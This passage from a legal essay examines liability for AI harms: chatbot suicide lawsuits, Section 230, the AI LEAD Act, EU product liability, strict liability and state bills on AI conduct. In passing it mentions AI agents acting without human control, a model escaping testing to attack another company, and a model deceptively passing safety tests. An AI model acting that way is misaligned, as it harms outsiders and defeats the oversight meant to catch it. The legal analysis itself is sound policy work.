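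The court would then weigh the alternative's benefits against the harm it would do. Suppose, for illustration, that the rule would interrupt 1,000 conversations for each death it prevented, and that the other 999 users were novelists, worried friends and people in no immediate danger. If a life is valued at $10 million, the rule is worthwhile unless the interruptions do those users an average of more than about $10,000 of harm each. Annoyance alone could never do that much. OpenAI's better argument is that some people in distress are safer talking to a chatbot than being cut off. If one of those 999 interruptions led to a death, it would cancel out the benefit. The case could therefore depend on evidence about how distressed people respond when a chatbot stops talking to them, and in California OpenAI would have to supply that evidence.

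Under either test the parents must still persuade a jury that a safer design would probably have saved their son.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Product liability applies only to products, so none of this matters if ChatGPT is a service or a collection of words. The leading decision on this question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app, mostly ones imitating *Game of Thrones* characters, and killed himself moments after a last exchange with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024.

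Because the defendants had asked the court to dismiss the case, Judge Anne Conway had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true. In her *Order* (2025) for the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, she ruled that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged design defects included the lack of age checks, the lack of any way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and characters programmed to imitate human mannerisms. The sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide were content, but Conway reasoned that these harmful conversations were only possible because of the design, so the product claims could proceed.

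The distinction comes from older cases about books and games. In 1991 a federal appeals court in California refused to treat a mushroom encyclopedia as a product after two readers who relied on it ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software might be one too. Conway also relied on a Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the company's app for distracting the driver. The trial court held that the app was a product because the complaint concerned how the app worked rather than any idea it conveyed.

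Courts have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. In October 2023 a Los Angeles judge held that they were not, though she let young users sue for negligence. A month later a federal judge in northern California looked at the platforms' features one by one and found several similar enough to physical products for the product liability claims to continue.

Separating design from content is harder for a chatbot than for a social network, which can add an age check without changing what anyone has written. When a language model's output includes stuttering, flirtation or a claim to be a licensed therapist, the supposed design feature consists of words. A plaintiff might argue that the company should have trained the model to respond differently to despair. Training is a design choice, but its purpose is to change what the model writes. Conway did not have to decide where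 such a claim belongs. A suit filed against OpenAI in October 2026 could raise the question more directly. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule by which she reduced the medication that was keeping her alive. OpenAI could compare this to the mushroom book. The parents could answer that a book gives every reader the same text, while ChatGPT worked out a schedule for one patient, which makes it more like a chart or an instrument.

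Conway also allowed claims against Google, which had not sold the app. A component's maker is liable if the component was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in fitting it into a product and the combination proved dangerous. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed models and specialised computing to Character.AI. Conway found this sufficient, but added that merely making similar technology public would not count as supplying a component. Her reasoning suggests that a developer that helps build its model into a customer's app could be liable for the app, while one that only publishes research could not.

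### Whether the output is protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, and courts have often used it to reject suits blaming films, music and games for a death. The defendants in Garcia argued that it barred every claim. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, as an earlier case had let a beer seller defend its customers' rights. But she questioned whether the chatbot's output was speech, because speech must express something. The defendants had compared chatbots to video game characters without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything.

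Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in a 2024 case about content moderation. Barrett thought that an algorithm written to remove a particular viewpoint carries out a human choice, but wondered whether the same is true when a company leaves the judgement to an AI model. Conway concluded that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech, but left the issue open for later in the case.

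In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the free-speech organisation FIRE calls this analysis cursory. It has a point about the users, who read chatbot output for information and ideas. A law that banned chatbots from discussing a political party would restrict what users could learn, whoever or whatever wrote the sentences. But the families could still win even if a court found that the output is speech. In 1997 a federal appeals court let relatives of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, and in 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the conviction of a young woman whose messages had pressed her boyfriend to kill himself. Requiring age checks would also restrict far less speech than awarding damages for a particular sentence.

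### Where the cases stand

No appeals court reviewed Conway's order, because she refused permission for an early appeal and the parties then settled. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the case in January 2026 and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies did not disclose the terms and that the filings contained no admission of liability. Other plaintiffs can still cite the order in their arguments, but it does not bind other judges, and no jury decided whether the app was defective.

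Raine is still in progress. In February 2026, a California court coordinated it with eleven other suits against OpenAI. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about harming themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reports that five of the eight cases discussed in the motion for coordination involve the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

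*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that four more private plaintiffs sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 14 October 2026, and that their lawyers expect the cases to join the coordinated proceeding. One case concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which brought the cases. Eight state attorneys general sued on the same day. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, so they can win by showing that the company misled people, without showing that a better design existed.

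Two other cases are closer than Garcia to the problem of catastrophic misuse, because they involve victims who never chose to use the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate is suing in federal court, blaming ChatGPT for his suicide, while a state case concerns ChatGPT's alleged role in her killing. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the estate's suit to wait for the state proceedings, Daily Journal (2026) reported. In Florida a woman has sued over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which she says ChatGPT encouraged. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

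### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects online services from liability for what other people post. It bars treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". The statute defines such a provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. The dispute over AI is whether a company whose model writes a sentence has helped to create it.

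A developer can argue that its model only recombines other people's text in response to a user's prompt. Section 230 already gives search engines immunity when they show extracts from websites. The argument is stronger when a chatbot quotes a web page accurately than when it composes something that appears nowhere else. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) makes the same distinction about Google's AI summaries, which rewrite other people's words and so resemble a newspaper article more than a list of links. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 as members of Congress, have said that it does not protect generative AI, though courts interpret a statute's words rather than its drafters' later opinions.

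Character.AI is a harder case than ChatGPT because its users can create characters for other people to talk to, so the company could argue that someone else supplied the character. Garcia alleged that such characters still rely mainly on the company's own programming and training data. A user may write only a two-line description of a character, and the company's model then generates the character's messages.

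Plaintiffs can also avoid Section 230 by suing over design. The parents of two young men killed in a high-speed crash sued Snapchat's maker, saying that a feature displaying a user's speed encouraged reckless driving. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 didn't apply, because the claim concerned the company's own product and not anybody's post. The Los Angeles judge took a similar approach to social media platforms, and later decided which of their features could support liability.

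The defendants in Garcia relied mainly on the First Amendment. A developer that uses both defences cannot easily claim that the output is its own speech and also that somebody else provided it. Relying on the users' right to receive speech, as Character Technologies did, avoids this contradiction. The defence is weaker still for AI agents, because an agent that breaks into a computer is not publishing anything.

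### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could end much of this uncertainty by declaring AI systems to be products. Durbin and Hawley's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would create a federal right to sue over them. Individuals, groups of claimants, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could bring cases.

A developer would be liable for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or a product that was unreasonably dangerous or defective. A deployer, meaning someone who uses or operates the system, would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally used it contrary to its intended purpose. Otherwise, the court would dismiss the deployer from the case, provided that the developer was also a defendant and could pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's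 reach, the deployer would have to pay and could then try to recover the money. Deployers such as hospitals and banks would therefore have a reason to avoid buying AI from a company that might go out of business.

The bill would also void contract terms that waive a customer's rights or unreasonably limit liability. It would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could still give stronger protection. Foreign developers would need a legal representative in the United States before making a system available there.

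The bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even over earlier harm. This would help existing victims, but it could not change how careful anyone was before the law passed. The bill would create a claim for defective design, but the sponsors' summary leaves courts to decide the hardest question, which is what counts as a reasonable alternative design for a language model.

### European law

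The European Union already counts software as a product under its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024 to replace its 1985 rules. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service after that date. It treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. It does not treat information as a product, so European courts may also have to separate a chatbot's design from its content.

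A product is defective under the directive if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider a system's cybersecurity and its ability to keep learning after release. The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but does not have to prove fault.

The directive makes that proof easier. Most European courts have nothing like the American procedure that lets a plaintiff search a company's files. Under the new rules, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose what it has, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these cases:

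- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

In technically complex cases, the court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but still faces excessive difficulty proving it after disclosure. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. A European family in the Raines' position could therefore ask for the company's safety tests and monitoring records, and a refusal would count against the company.

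The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, where a company had breached a duty of care, presume that the breach caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it saw no prospect of agreement and withdrew the proposal later that year. The Product Liability Directive compensates only individual people, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of personal data files. If an AI agent ruins a company's systems, the company must therefore rely on the national laws of the member states, without the disclosure and causation rules in the withdrawn directive.

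National courts can still hold AI companies responsible in other ways. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. According to Schneier, the court rejected the defence that users could check the facts themselves and described the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The court thus treated AI output as the company's own words, as American plaintiffs want courts to do under Section 230. Schneier calculates that Google could be producing 16,000 erroneous summaries a second. Most of those errors would harm nobody, and the figure assumes that every search produces a summary and that about 10 per cent of summaries are wrong.

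### Which disasters product liability would reach

Product liability grew up around injuries from things that people buy. The table applies it to several possible disasters.

| Disaster | Covered? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses a released model to start an epidemic | Yes, for deaths and illness | Proving that a safer design existed and would have stopped the criminal |
| A released agent disables a hospital's computers and patients die | Yes, for the patients | The hospital's lost income is mostly excluded |
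| A released agent halts payments between banks | Mostly no | The losses are purely economic |
| A model escapes during internal testing and attacks other companies | Probably not | The developer has not sold or distributed it |
| Thieves steal and use an unreleased model | Probably not | The developer did not put it on the market |

The American Law Institute defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption", and includes other things distributed in a similar way. A free chatbot can qualify, since its owner distributes it as part of a business. A model still in testing probably does not qualify, so the victim of an escape like the Hugging Face attack would need another kind of claim. European law has the same gap, although a company that used an unreleased model in its ordinary business might have "put it into service" under the directive.

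Campaigners and state officials have tried consumer law instead. Iowa's suit against OpenAI includes a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents, according to Bernard and Hendrix. In its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Irreplaceable Education Fund sues five AI companies over incidents in which agents allegedly acted without human control, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The suit asks a California court to order the companies to change their conduct, so winning it would not compensate the people whose systems the agents entered. The AI LEAD Act might go further, because its definition of a developer includes someone who builds a system only for their own use.

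The rule against recovering purely economic losses applies to product liability too, and could matter even more in a large disaster. In 2015 a gas storage leak near Los Angeles forced thousands of households from their homes for months. Local businesses lost their customers and sued for negligence, but the California Supreme Court rejected their claims in 2019. If an AI agent brought down a payment network for a week without injuring anyone or breaking any machine, the losses might run to many billions of dollars, and product liability alone would give the developer little reason to prevent them.

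Even a deadly disaster may be hard to trace to a defect. The Product Liability Directive allows a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states can remove this defence in some circumstances. A developer could use it if a model had passed every test that then existed by behaving deceptively. In a case of biological misuse, the developer would argue that its model supplied information and that information is not a product. The victims would have a stronger claim if they challenged the missing safeguard rather than the model's answer, for the same reason that Garcia's complaint about age checks was stronger than her complaint about the conversations.

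The victims would also need to identify a better design. If other developers had filters that blocked the same request, a jury could compare the models. If every capable model could give the same help, the only safer design might be a less capable model, and courts tend to regard that as a different product. The American Law Institute accepts that some products, such as an exploding cigar, are so dangerous and so useless that they are defective even without a safer alternative. A model that also writes software and helps doctors diagnose patients is much more useful than that. In California, its developer would at least have to prove that those benefits outweighed the danger.

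## Strict liability without proof of fault

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was, so a developer would owe damages if its model hurt someone despite every reasonable precaution. It could also owe damages if a model escaped during testing and caused harm before the company had distributed any product. American courts already impose strict liability for a few activities, and some scholars and legislators want to extend it to frontier AI.

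### Blasting and wild animals

Someone hit by flying rock from a blasting site doesn't have to prove that the blaster was careless. Nor does someone whose neighbour's pet tiger bites off their hand. Wild animals have a rule of their own, while blasting belongs to a wider category, abnormally dangerous activities. These are uncommon activities that can create large risks for others even when the people doing them are careful, as Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?*

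The doctrine grew out of an English case from the 1860s, in which a mill owner's new reservoir burst into old mine workings and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. In 1868 the House of Lords made the mill owner pay, although he had not been careless himself.

A plaintiff must still prove causation and damage, and the harm must come from the danger that makes the activity abnormal. In 1954 the Supreme Court of Washington rejected a mink farmer's claim against a company whose blasting, more than two miles away, had frightened mother mink into killing their young. The court reasoned that blasting is exceptionally dangerous because of debris and shock waves, not because it upsets nervous animals. A court applying the doctrine to AI would also have to specify the abnormal danger. That danger would presumably include helping someone release a pathogen but not giving bad tax advice. The doctrine also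 mainly covers physical injury and property damage, so it would give little help to businesses that lose money when an AI agent halts payments between banks.

### Six factors applied to a frontier model

A judge decides whether an activity qualifies for strict liability. The American Law Institute's 1977 summary of tort law lists six factors for the judge to weigh. A plaintiff doesn't need all six, but usually needs several.

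1. A high degree of risk. A model that drafts letters creates little risk of physical harm. Plaintiffs have a better argument about models that can hack, help make weapons or act for long periods without supervision. They could also cite the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who, as Weil points out, all signed a statement describing the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority.
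2. Harm that is likely to be great. This is the easiest factor for plaintiffs, given the prospect of an epidemic or an attack on a power grid.
3. A risk that reasonable care cannot eliminate. Nobody knows how to make very capable models reliably safe. But in 1990 a federal appeals court refused to make a chemical company strictly liable for a toxic leak from a rail car near Chicago, because careful maintenance could have prevented the leak. If a model escaped through an obvious hole in a test environment, its developer could argue that negligence law was enough.
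4. An activity that is not in common use. This is the most awkward factor for AI.
5. An unsuitable location. Blasting is worse in a city than in a desert. The location of a data centre matters much less, because a model's actions can cause harm anywhere on the internet. A court might instead consider whether the developer isolated the model from outside networks.
6. Danger that outweighs the activity's value to the community. Developers can point to uses in medicine, science and software, and most judges would hesitate to declare that AI does more harm than good.

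In 2010 the Institute published a shorter test, under which an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common use and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Plaintiffs no longer have to argue about the overall value of AI, but showing that the activity is in common use is now enough to defeat a strict liability claim.

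More than a billion people use AI, so a developer could compare it to driving. Driving kills many people, but the law has never classed it as an abnormally dangerous activity, partly because most of the community drives and accepts similar risks from others. Plaintiffs would answer that using a model differs from training one. Only a few companies train frontier models, just as only a few use explosives, even though many people live and work in buildings that required blasting.

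The answer is good, but power lines and gas mains are a difficult counterexample. The Institute's 2010 commentary treats them as being in common use, although only utilities operate them, because they reach almost everyone's home. A chatbot on a billion phones seems similar. Plaintiffs would do better to define the activity more narrowly, for example as testing models whose abilities are still unknown. The public doesn't take part in such testing, and the definition covers accidents like the attack on Hugging Face. Defining the activity as the use of autonomous agents would work less well, because the argument would weaken as agents spread and their total risk grew.

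The doctrine may also cover some crimes by outsiders. In 1978 the Alaska Supreme Court held a company strictly liable for the damage done when thieves blew up its store of explosives. The court reasoned that storing explosives is dangerous because they can explode, whoever sets them off. The victims of an attack with stolen model weights could make a similar argument, though the harm would come only after the thieves had taken the weights away and used them.

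### The harm that remains after reasonable care

Negligence and strict liability often lead a company to take the same precautions, but they differ in who bears the remaining risk. This affects how much of a risky activity the company does, which economists call the activity level.

Suppose a company rents out AI agents in batches. Each additional batch earns less than the one before, and each causes an expected $2 million of harm to outsiders, even with reasonable care. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars.

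| Batch | Profit after paying for reasonable care | Expected harm to outsiders | Does the company run it under negligence? | Does it run it under strict liability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Second | 6 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Third | 3 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Fourth | 1 | 2 | Yes | No |

Under negligence, the careful company owes nothing, so it runs all four batches. It makes $20 million in profit and outsiders lose $8 million, for a net gain of $12 million. Under strict liability, it must pay for the harm, so it stops after three batches. Its profit before damages falls to $19 million, but the harm falls to $6 million, so the net gain rises to $13 million. The fourth batch would add $1 million in profit and $2 million in harm, and only strict liability gives the company a reason not to run it.

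A court could in principle find the fourth batch negligent, but courts seldom examine decisions of that kind. If Weil hit someone with his SUV, to use his example, the court would ask whether he was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to others. He expects courts to treat the decision to train or release a powerful model the same way.

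Strict liability also gives developers a reason to take precautions that nobody yet requires. Suppose a developer takes all the usual safeguards and its models are still expected to cause $400 million of damage. For $50 million it could fund research with a 40 per cent chance of halving that damage. The research would prevent $80 million of damage on average, so a strictly liable developer that could pay for the damage would fund it. A developer liable only for negligence would not have to pay for the damage, so the research would save it nothing.

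This incentive weakens if other companies can use the results. If four developers each expected $100 million of damage and could all use the same discovery, society would still gain $80 million, but each company would save only $20 million, so none would spend $50 million on the research alone. Weil accepts that liability leaves companies with too little reason to fund such research, so he proposes prizes, other subsidies and direct government investment.

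### Gabriel Weil's case

Weil objects to negligence mainly because it rewards developers for following standard practice, even when that practice may not be good enough. In one of his examples, OpenAI does all the usual training and testing before releasing a model, although its engineers know that the safeguards probably won't hold. Someone then gets around them and runs a huge internet scam. Weil thinks OpenAI would probably escape liability. He may be too pessimistic about breach, since the engineers' knowledge would be useful evidence of carelessness, but the victims would also face limits on recovering purely economic losses.

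Anthropic endorsed a standard of this kind in a 2024 letter about a California safety bill, accepting that a developer should share liability if its safety plan fell short of best practice in a way that contributed to a catastrophe. Weil replies that Anthropic itself described the field's best practices as a subject of original research. A developer might follow all of them and still have a model that could help shut down a city's power supply. The responsible choice might then be to wait for better safeguards, but a developer that isn't liable if it follows best practice has little financial reason to wait.

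Weil also thinks strict liability makes better use of developers' knowledge of their models, which exceeds that of regulators and juries. Developers who expect to pay for all the harm can use that knowledge to decide which safeguards are worth the expense, without a rule that specifies them. *The Conversation*'s article *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues on grounds of fairness that strict liability would move the risk from society to the companies seeking large revenues from AI.

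Weil also argues that strict liability is easier for courts to apply than negligence, because a jury doesn't have to decide how much care a highly technical task required. He is right about breach, but courts would still have to decide whether the model caused the injury. Plaintiffs would probably also bring more claims if they no longer needed evidence of carelessness.

All of this assumes that the company can pay. Weil would add punitive damages for risks too large to compensate.

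### Judging a system as if it were a person

A narrower proposal borrows from employment law. If a delivery driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the employer must pay, even if it chose and trained the driver well. The cyclist only has to show that the driver was at fault. When an AI agent causes similar harm, there may be no human in the driver's position. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Weil, by then at the University of Houston, as saying of such cases, "And yet no one could be liable under current law." Weil's article *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) calls for changes that would make companies legally responsible for what their systems do.

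Weil advised on bills in Rhode Island and New York that follow this approach. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025) would make the developer of a very large model liable, regardless of care, if three conditions hold:

- The model did something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult human of sound mind had done it.
- This factually and proximately caused the injury.
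- Neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

Some torts and crimes, such as fraud, require a particular state of mind. Under the bill, the court would presume that the model had that state of mind if a person who acted the same way would have had it. The developer could offer evidence against the presumption, but could not argue that AI systems have no mental states. The bill excludes defamation.

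A developer would have two defences. It could show that the model met the standard of care for humans doing the same job. Or it could show a "capabilities failure", meaning that the model fell short of what the user wanted without doing anything that would be wrongful in a person. For example, an agent might fail to find a cheaper supplier.

Because of these defences, the rule is milder than strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. If a child runs in front of a self-driving car and no careful human could have stopped in time, the developer owes nothing under the bill, but would have to pay if operating the car were an abnormally dangerous activity. The bill therefore makes developers liable when careful development still produces a system that behaves badly, but not for all the harm that remains after reasonable care.

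In testimony for the Rhode Island bill, Weil (2025) argued that product liability would not fill this gap, because its test for defective design protects victims only slightly better than negligence does. Under the bill, a plaintiff would not have to describe a safer model.

### The bills in Rhode Island and New York

The New York State Assembly's *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced that June, closely resembles H 5224. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026), introduced the following February, is broader but gives developers stronger defences.

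| | Rhode Island, 2025 | New York, 2025 | Rhode Island, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and many modified copies | Same threshold, with no separate category for modified copies | Any AI system |
| Who can sue | Non-users | Non-users | Users and non-users |
| No claim if a user or modifier | Intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it | Intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it | Intended the conduct or caused it through negligence |
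| Claims the defences block | Strict liability under the bill | Strict liability under the bill | Claims under the bill, the common law and existing statutes |

None of the three had become law by the summer of 2026. The New York Assembly sent its bill back to the science and technology committee on 7 January 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025). The 2026 Rhode Island bill failed along with several other AI proposals, as Castro (2026) reported in *What Rhode Island lawmakers did — and didn't do — on AI*.

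All three bills are much better suited to rogue agents than to misuse. If a terrorist gets a model to help with a biological weapon, the user intended the conduct, so the developer is not liable under any of the bills. The victims would have to sue for negligence or under product liability law instead.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both the developer and the user of the agents. The 2025 bills, read literally, would exempt it from strict liability if it could reasonably have anticipated the attack, which is when it most deserves to pay. Hugging Face could still sue for negligence, but it would again have difficulty recovering economic losses. The bills also don't define "non-user." A court would probably not exclude a pedestrian injured by someone else's agent merely because the pedestrian had used the same model to write an email, but the drafters should have settled the point because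 so many people use these models.

H 8052 would help some people whom the 2025 bills exclude. The man whose agent agreed to an expensive sponsorship at Davos was a user, so he could at least bring a claim. But the bill's "absolute" defences could take away rights that victims already have. For example, a carmaker might know of a cheap software fix that would prevent a kind of crash no human driver could avoid, and ignore it. Today an injured pedestrian could sue for negligence or defective design. Under H 8052 the carmaker could defeat both claims by showing that its car drove as well as a careful human. The defences also refer to a "covered model", a term the 2026 bill never defines, so a court would have to decide which systems they protect.

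### Trahan's draft and Ohm's testimony

At the federal level, Representative Trahan's CLAIM Act would also hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, Stanciuc reports. The name stands for Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct, according to Trahan's release, carried by Targeted News Service. Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act, by contrast, would let a developer avoid liability by having reasonable safeguards against hacking. Trahan released the CLAIM Act as a discussion draft, a text that invites comments before a member formally introduces a bill.

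Testifying before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley, Paul Ohm urged Congress to make developers strictly liable. He saw the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices as another route to accountability, besides state tort law. He also praised the common law as "flexible and adaptable enough" to deal with new situations, Roll Call reported. That praise is consistent with asking Congress to change the law, because judges adapt it slowly, and a court that adapted negligence to AI would still require proof of carelessness.

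According to Stanciuc, Treasury Secretary Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety would be that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate." Taken literally, this describes strict liability, but Bessent was defending existing law, which mostly requires fault.

Most Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee were more worried about slowing American companies down. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to compete with China.

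### Innovation that benefits outsiders

The strongest economic objection to strict liability, made by Ramakrishnan, is that it can deter developers from releasing models whose benefits they cannot fully charge for. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $10 million, give outsiders benefits worth $30 million and cause them $15 million of harm even with reasonable care. A strictly liable developer would lose $5 million by releasing the model, so it would not release it, and society would lose a net benefit of $25 million. Under negligence, a developer that took reasonable care would not be liable for the harm, so it would release the model.

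The subsidy Weil proposes would work here if it exceeded $5 million. Weil notes that Congress already spends billions subsidizing AI, and he regards freedom from liability as a badly targeted subsidy. He is right in this example, because the more dangerous model's developer would gain more from it. If another model produced the same benefits but did only $2 million of harm, freedom from liability would be worth $2 million to its developer and $15 million to the developer of the more dangerous model. Weil also expects developers to find many ways to reduce harm without giving up much of the benefit, in which case liability would mostly push them to reduce harm.

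But his reply depends on Congress getting the subsidies roughly right. Officials would have to estimate how much a model helps people who never pay for it, which may be as hard as estimating its risks. A legislature might also adopt strict liability and never provide the matching subsidy. If that is likely, Ramakrishnan's preference for negligence makes more sense. Other proposals would combine strict liability with a cap on damages.

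The objection is weaker against the human-conduct bills, which would hold a developer liable only for behaviour that would be wrongful in a person, not for every injury connected with a useful model. Society loses little if companies hold back agents that commit fraud.

Developers might also move abroad. Weil answers that a foreign company would still be liable for harm it did in a country with strict rules, but concedes that victims may not be able to collect if the company has no assets there. He suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, though he doubts the United States and China would agree to one.

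### Deployers, users and shared control

A developer doesn't control everything its model does. Eastland observes that the model's behaviour also depends on the people who deploy it. It is unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they instruct it to do. If a hospital gives a scheduling agent access to its drug pumps, the hospital could probably prevent an accident more cheaply than the developer. If the developer had to pay for all the harm, the hospital might have too little reason to be careful.

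Contracts can solve part of this problem. A strictly liable developer could charge more for risky uses, require human approval for certain actions, or make the hospital promise to cover the losses it causes. These arrangements work less well for a free chatbot with millions of anonymous users.

The state bills spare the developer when the user was at fault, which makes liability all or nothing. Suppose the hospital carelessly gives the agent too much access, and the agent then falsifies records it had no need to touch. Both contributed to the harm, but the developer could argue that the hospital's negligence led to the agent's conduct and pay nothing under H 8052. Developers would then have a reason to argue in every case that the user was careless, and plaintiffs would lose much of the simplicity that strict liability was meant to give them. It would be better to let the victim collect from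 either company and have the two divide the cost afterwards, as most states already allow when several defendants are liable.

### Small companies and open models

Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, argues that special penalties for AI would discourage people from using it and favour rich companies over start-ups and nonprofits. He also rejects the idea that AI needs its own liability rules. Supporters of the Rhode Island and New York bills can answer that a person who did the same thing would already be liable, so the bills apply an existing standard of behaviour to AI.

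The training threshold addresses much of the complaint about small companies, because few start-ups can spend more than $100 million training a single model. But the threshold measures computing power and cost rather than danger, and a later model could be equally capable and cost far less to train. H 5224 also leaves a gap for modified copies. If a company spent $5 million retraining a covered model, the result would cost too much to count as a derivative and too little to count as a new covered model. H 8052 avoids this gap by dropping the threshold, but a student who retrains a small open model at home could then be strictly liable as a developer.

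Strict liability is particularly difficult for open-weight developers because they give their models away, so they can't add the cost of expected harm to the price or stop a dangerous user. According to National Law Review, critics of another New York bill similarly argued that liability for other people's misuse would discourage companies from releasing free models. The human-conduct bills mostly avoid this problem by excluding harm that a user intended. A general rule of strict liability for frontier models would need a similar exception to avoid it.

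A small developer's inability to afford strict liability is not always a good reason to exempt it. A tiger is just as dangerous when its owner is poor, and if the owner can't pay, the person bitten bears the loss. The same is true of a small company with a dangerous model. The argument for exempting small developers is better when their models create little risk, but strict liability should then cost them little anyway.

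### Judges' reluctance

Courts have rarely added modern technologies to the list of abnormally dangerous activities. In 1985, for example, Maryland's highest court refused to treat making and selling handguns as abnormally dangerous, although it created a separate rule of strict liability for manufacturers of cheap, poorly made handguns that criminals favoured. The state legislature abolished that rule three years later. If a court made AI developers strictly liable, a legislature might abolish that rule too.

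Weil has argued that courts can and should extend the doctrine. He would prefer legislation, though, because developers will change their behaviour only if they know the rule in advance, and lawsuits could take many years to establish it. A statute could also settle whether AI is in common use, a question judges in different states might answer differently. So far, however, legislators have been almost as cautious as judges.

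## Harm too large to pay for and harm that cannot be undone

Strict liability can make a developer pay for harm that it took every care to avoid, but no rule can make it pay more than it has. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay a damages award in full, though some use the term only for people with no assets at all. The Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, uses the broader meaning and points out that drugs with bad side effects, explosions and oil spills can ruin even large companies.

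### What a company with limited assets expects to pay

Someone with $30,000 who causes an accident loses the same amount whether the victim's losses come to $30,000 or $100,000. More generally, a company with assets *A* that does harm *L* pays whichever is smaller. If the chance of the harm is *p*, the company's expected payment under strict liability is

*p* × min(*A*, *L*)

Suppose a developer has $100 billion, and its next model has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. A precaution costing $300 million would halve that chance.

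| | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the precaution | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Expected loss with the precaution | $500 million | $50 million |
| Saving | $500 million | $50 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $300 million | $300 million |
| Worth buying? | Yes | No |

The developer knows the risk exactly, and a court would award the full $1 trillion, but the developer still does better by skipping the precaution because it can lose only the $100 billion it has. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had more than $600 billion in assets. The developer also has little reason to make the disaster smaller. An emergency system that limited the damage to $200 billion would prevent four-fifths of the harm, but the developer would still lose its whole $100 billion.

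A high share price doesn't mean an AI company could pay for a catastrophe. Much of its market value comes from expected future profits, and those expectations would collapse if its model had just caused thousands of deaths. Shareholders lose what they invested but do not owe the rest of the award, except in rare cases where a court disregards the company's separate legal identity.

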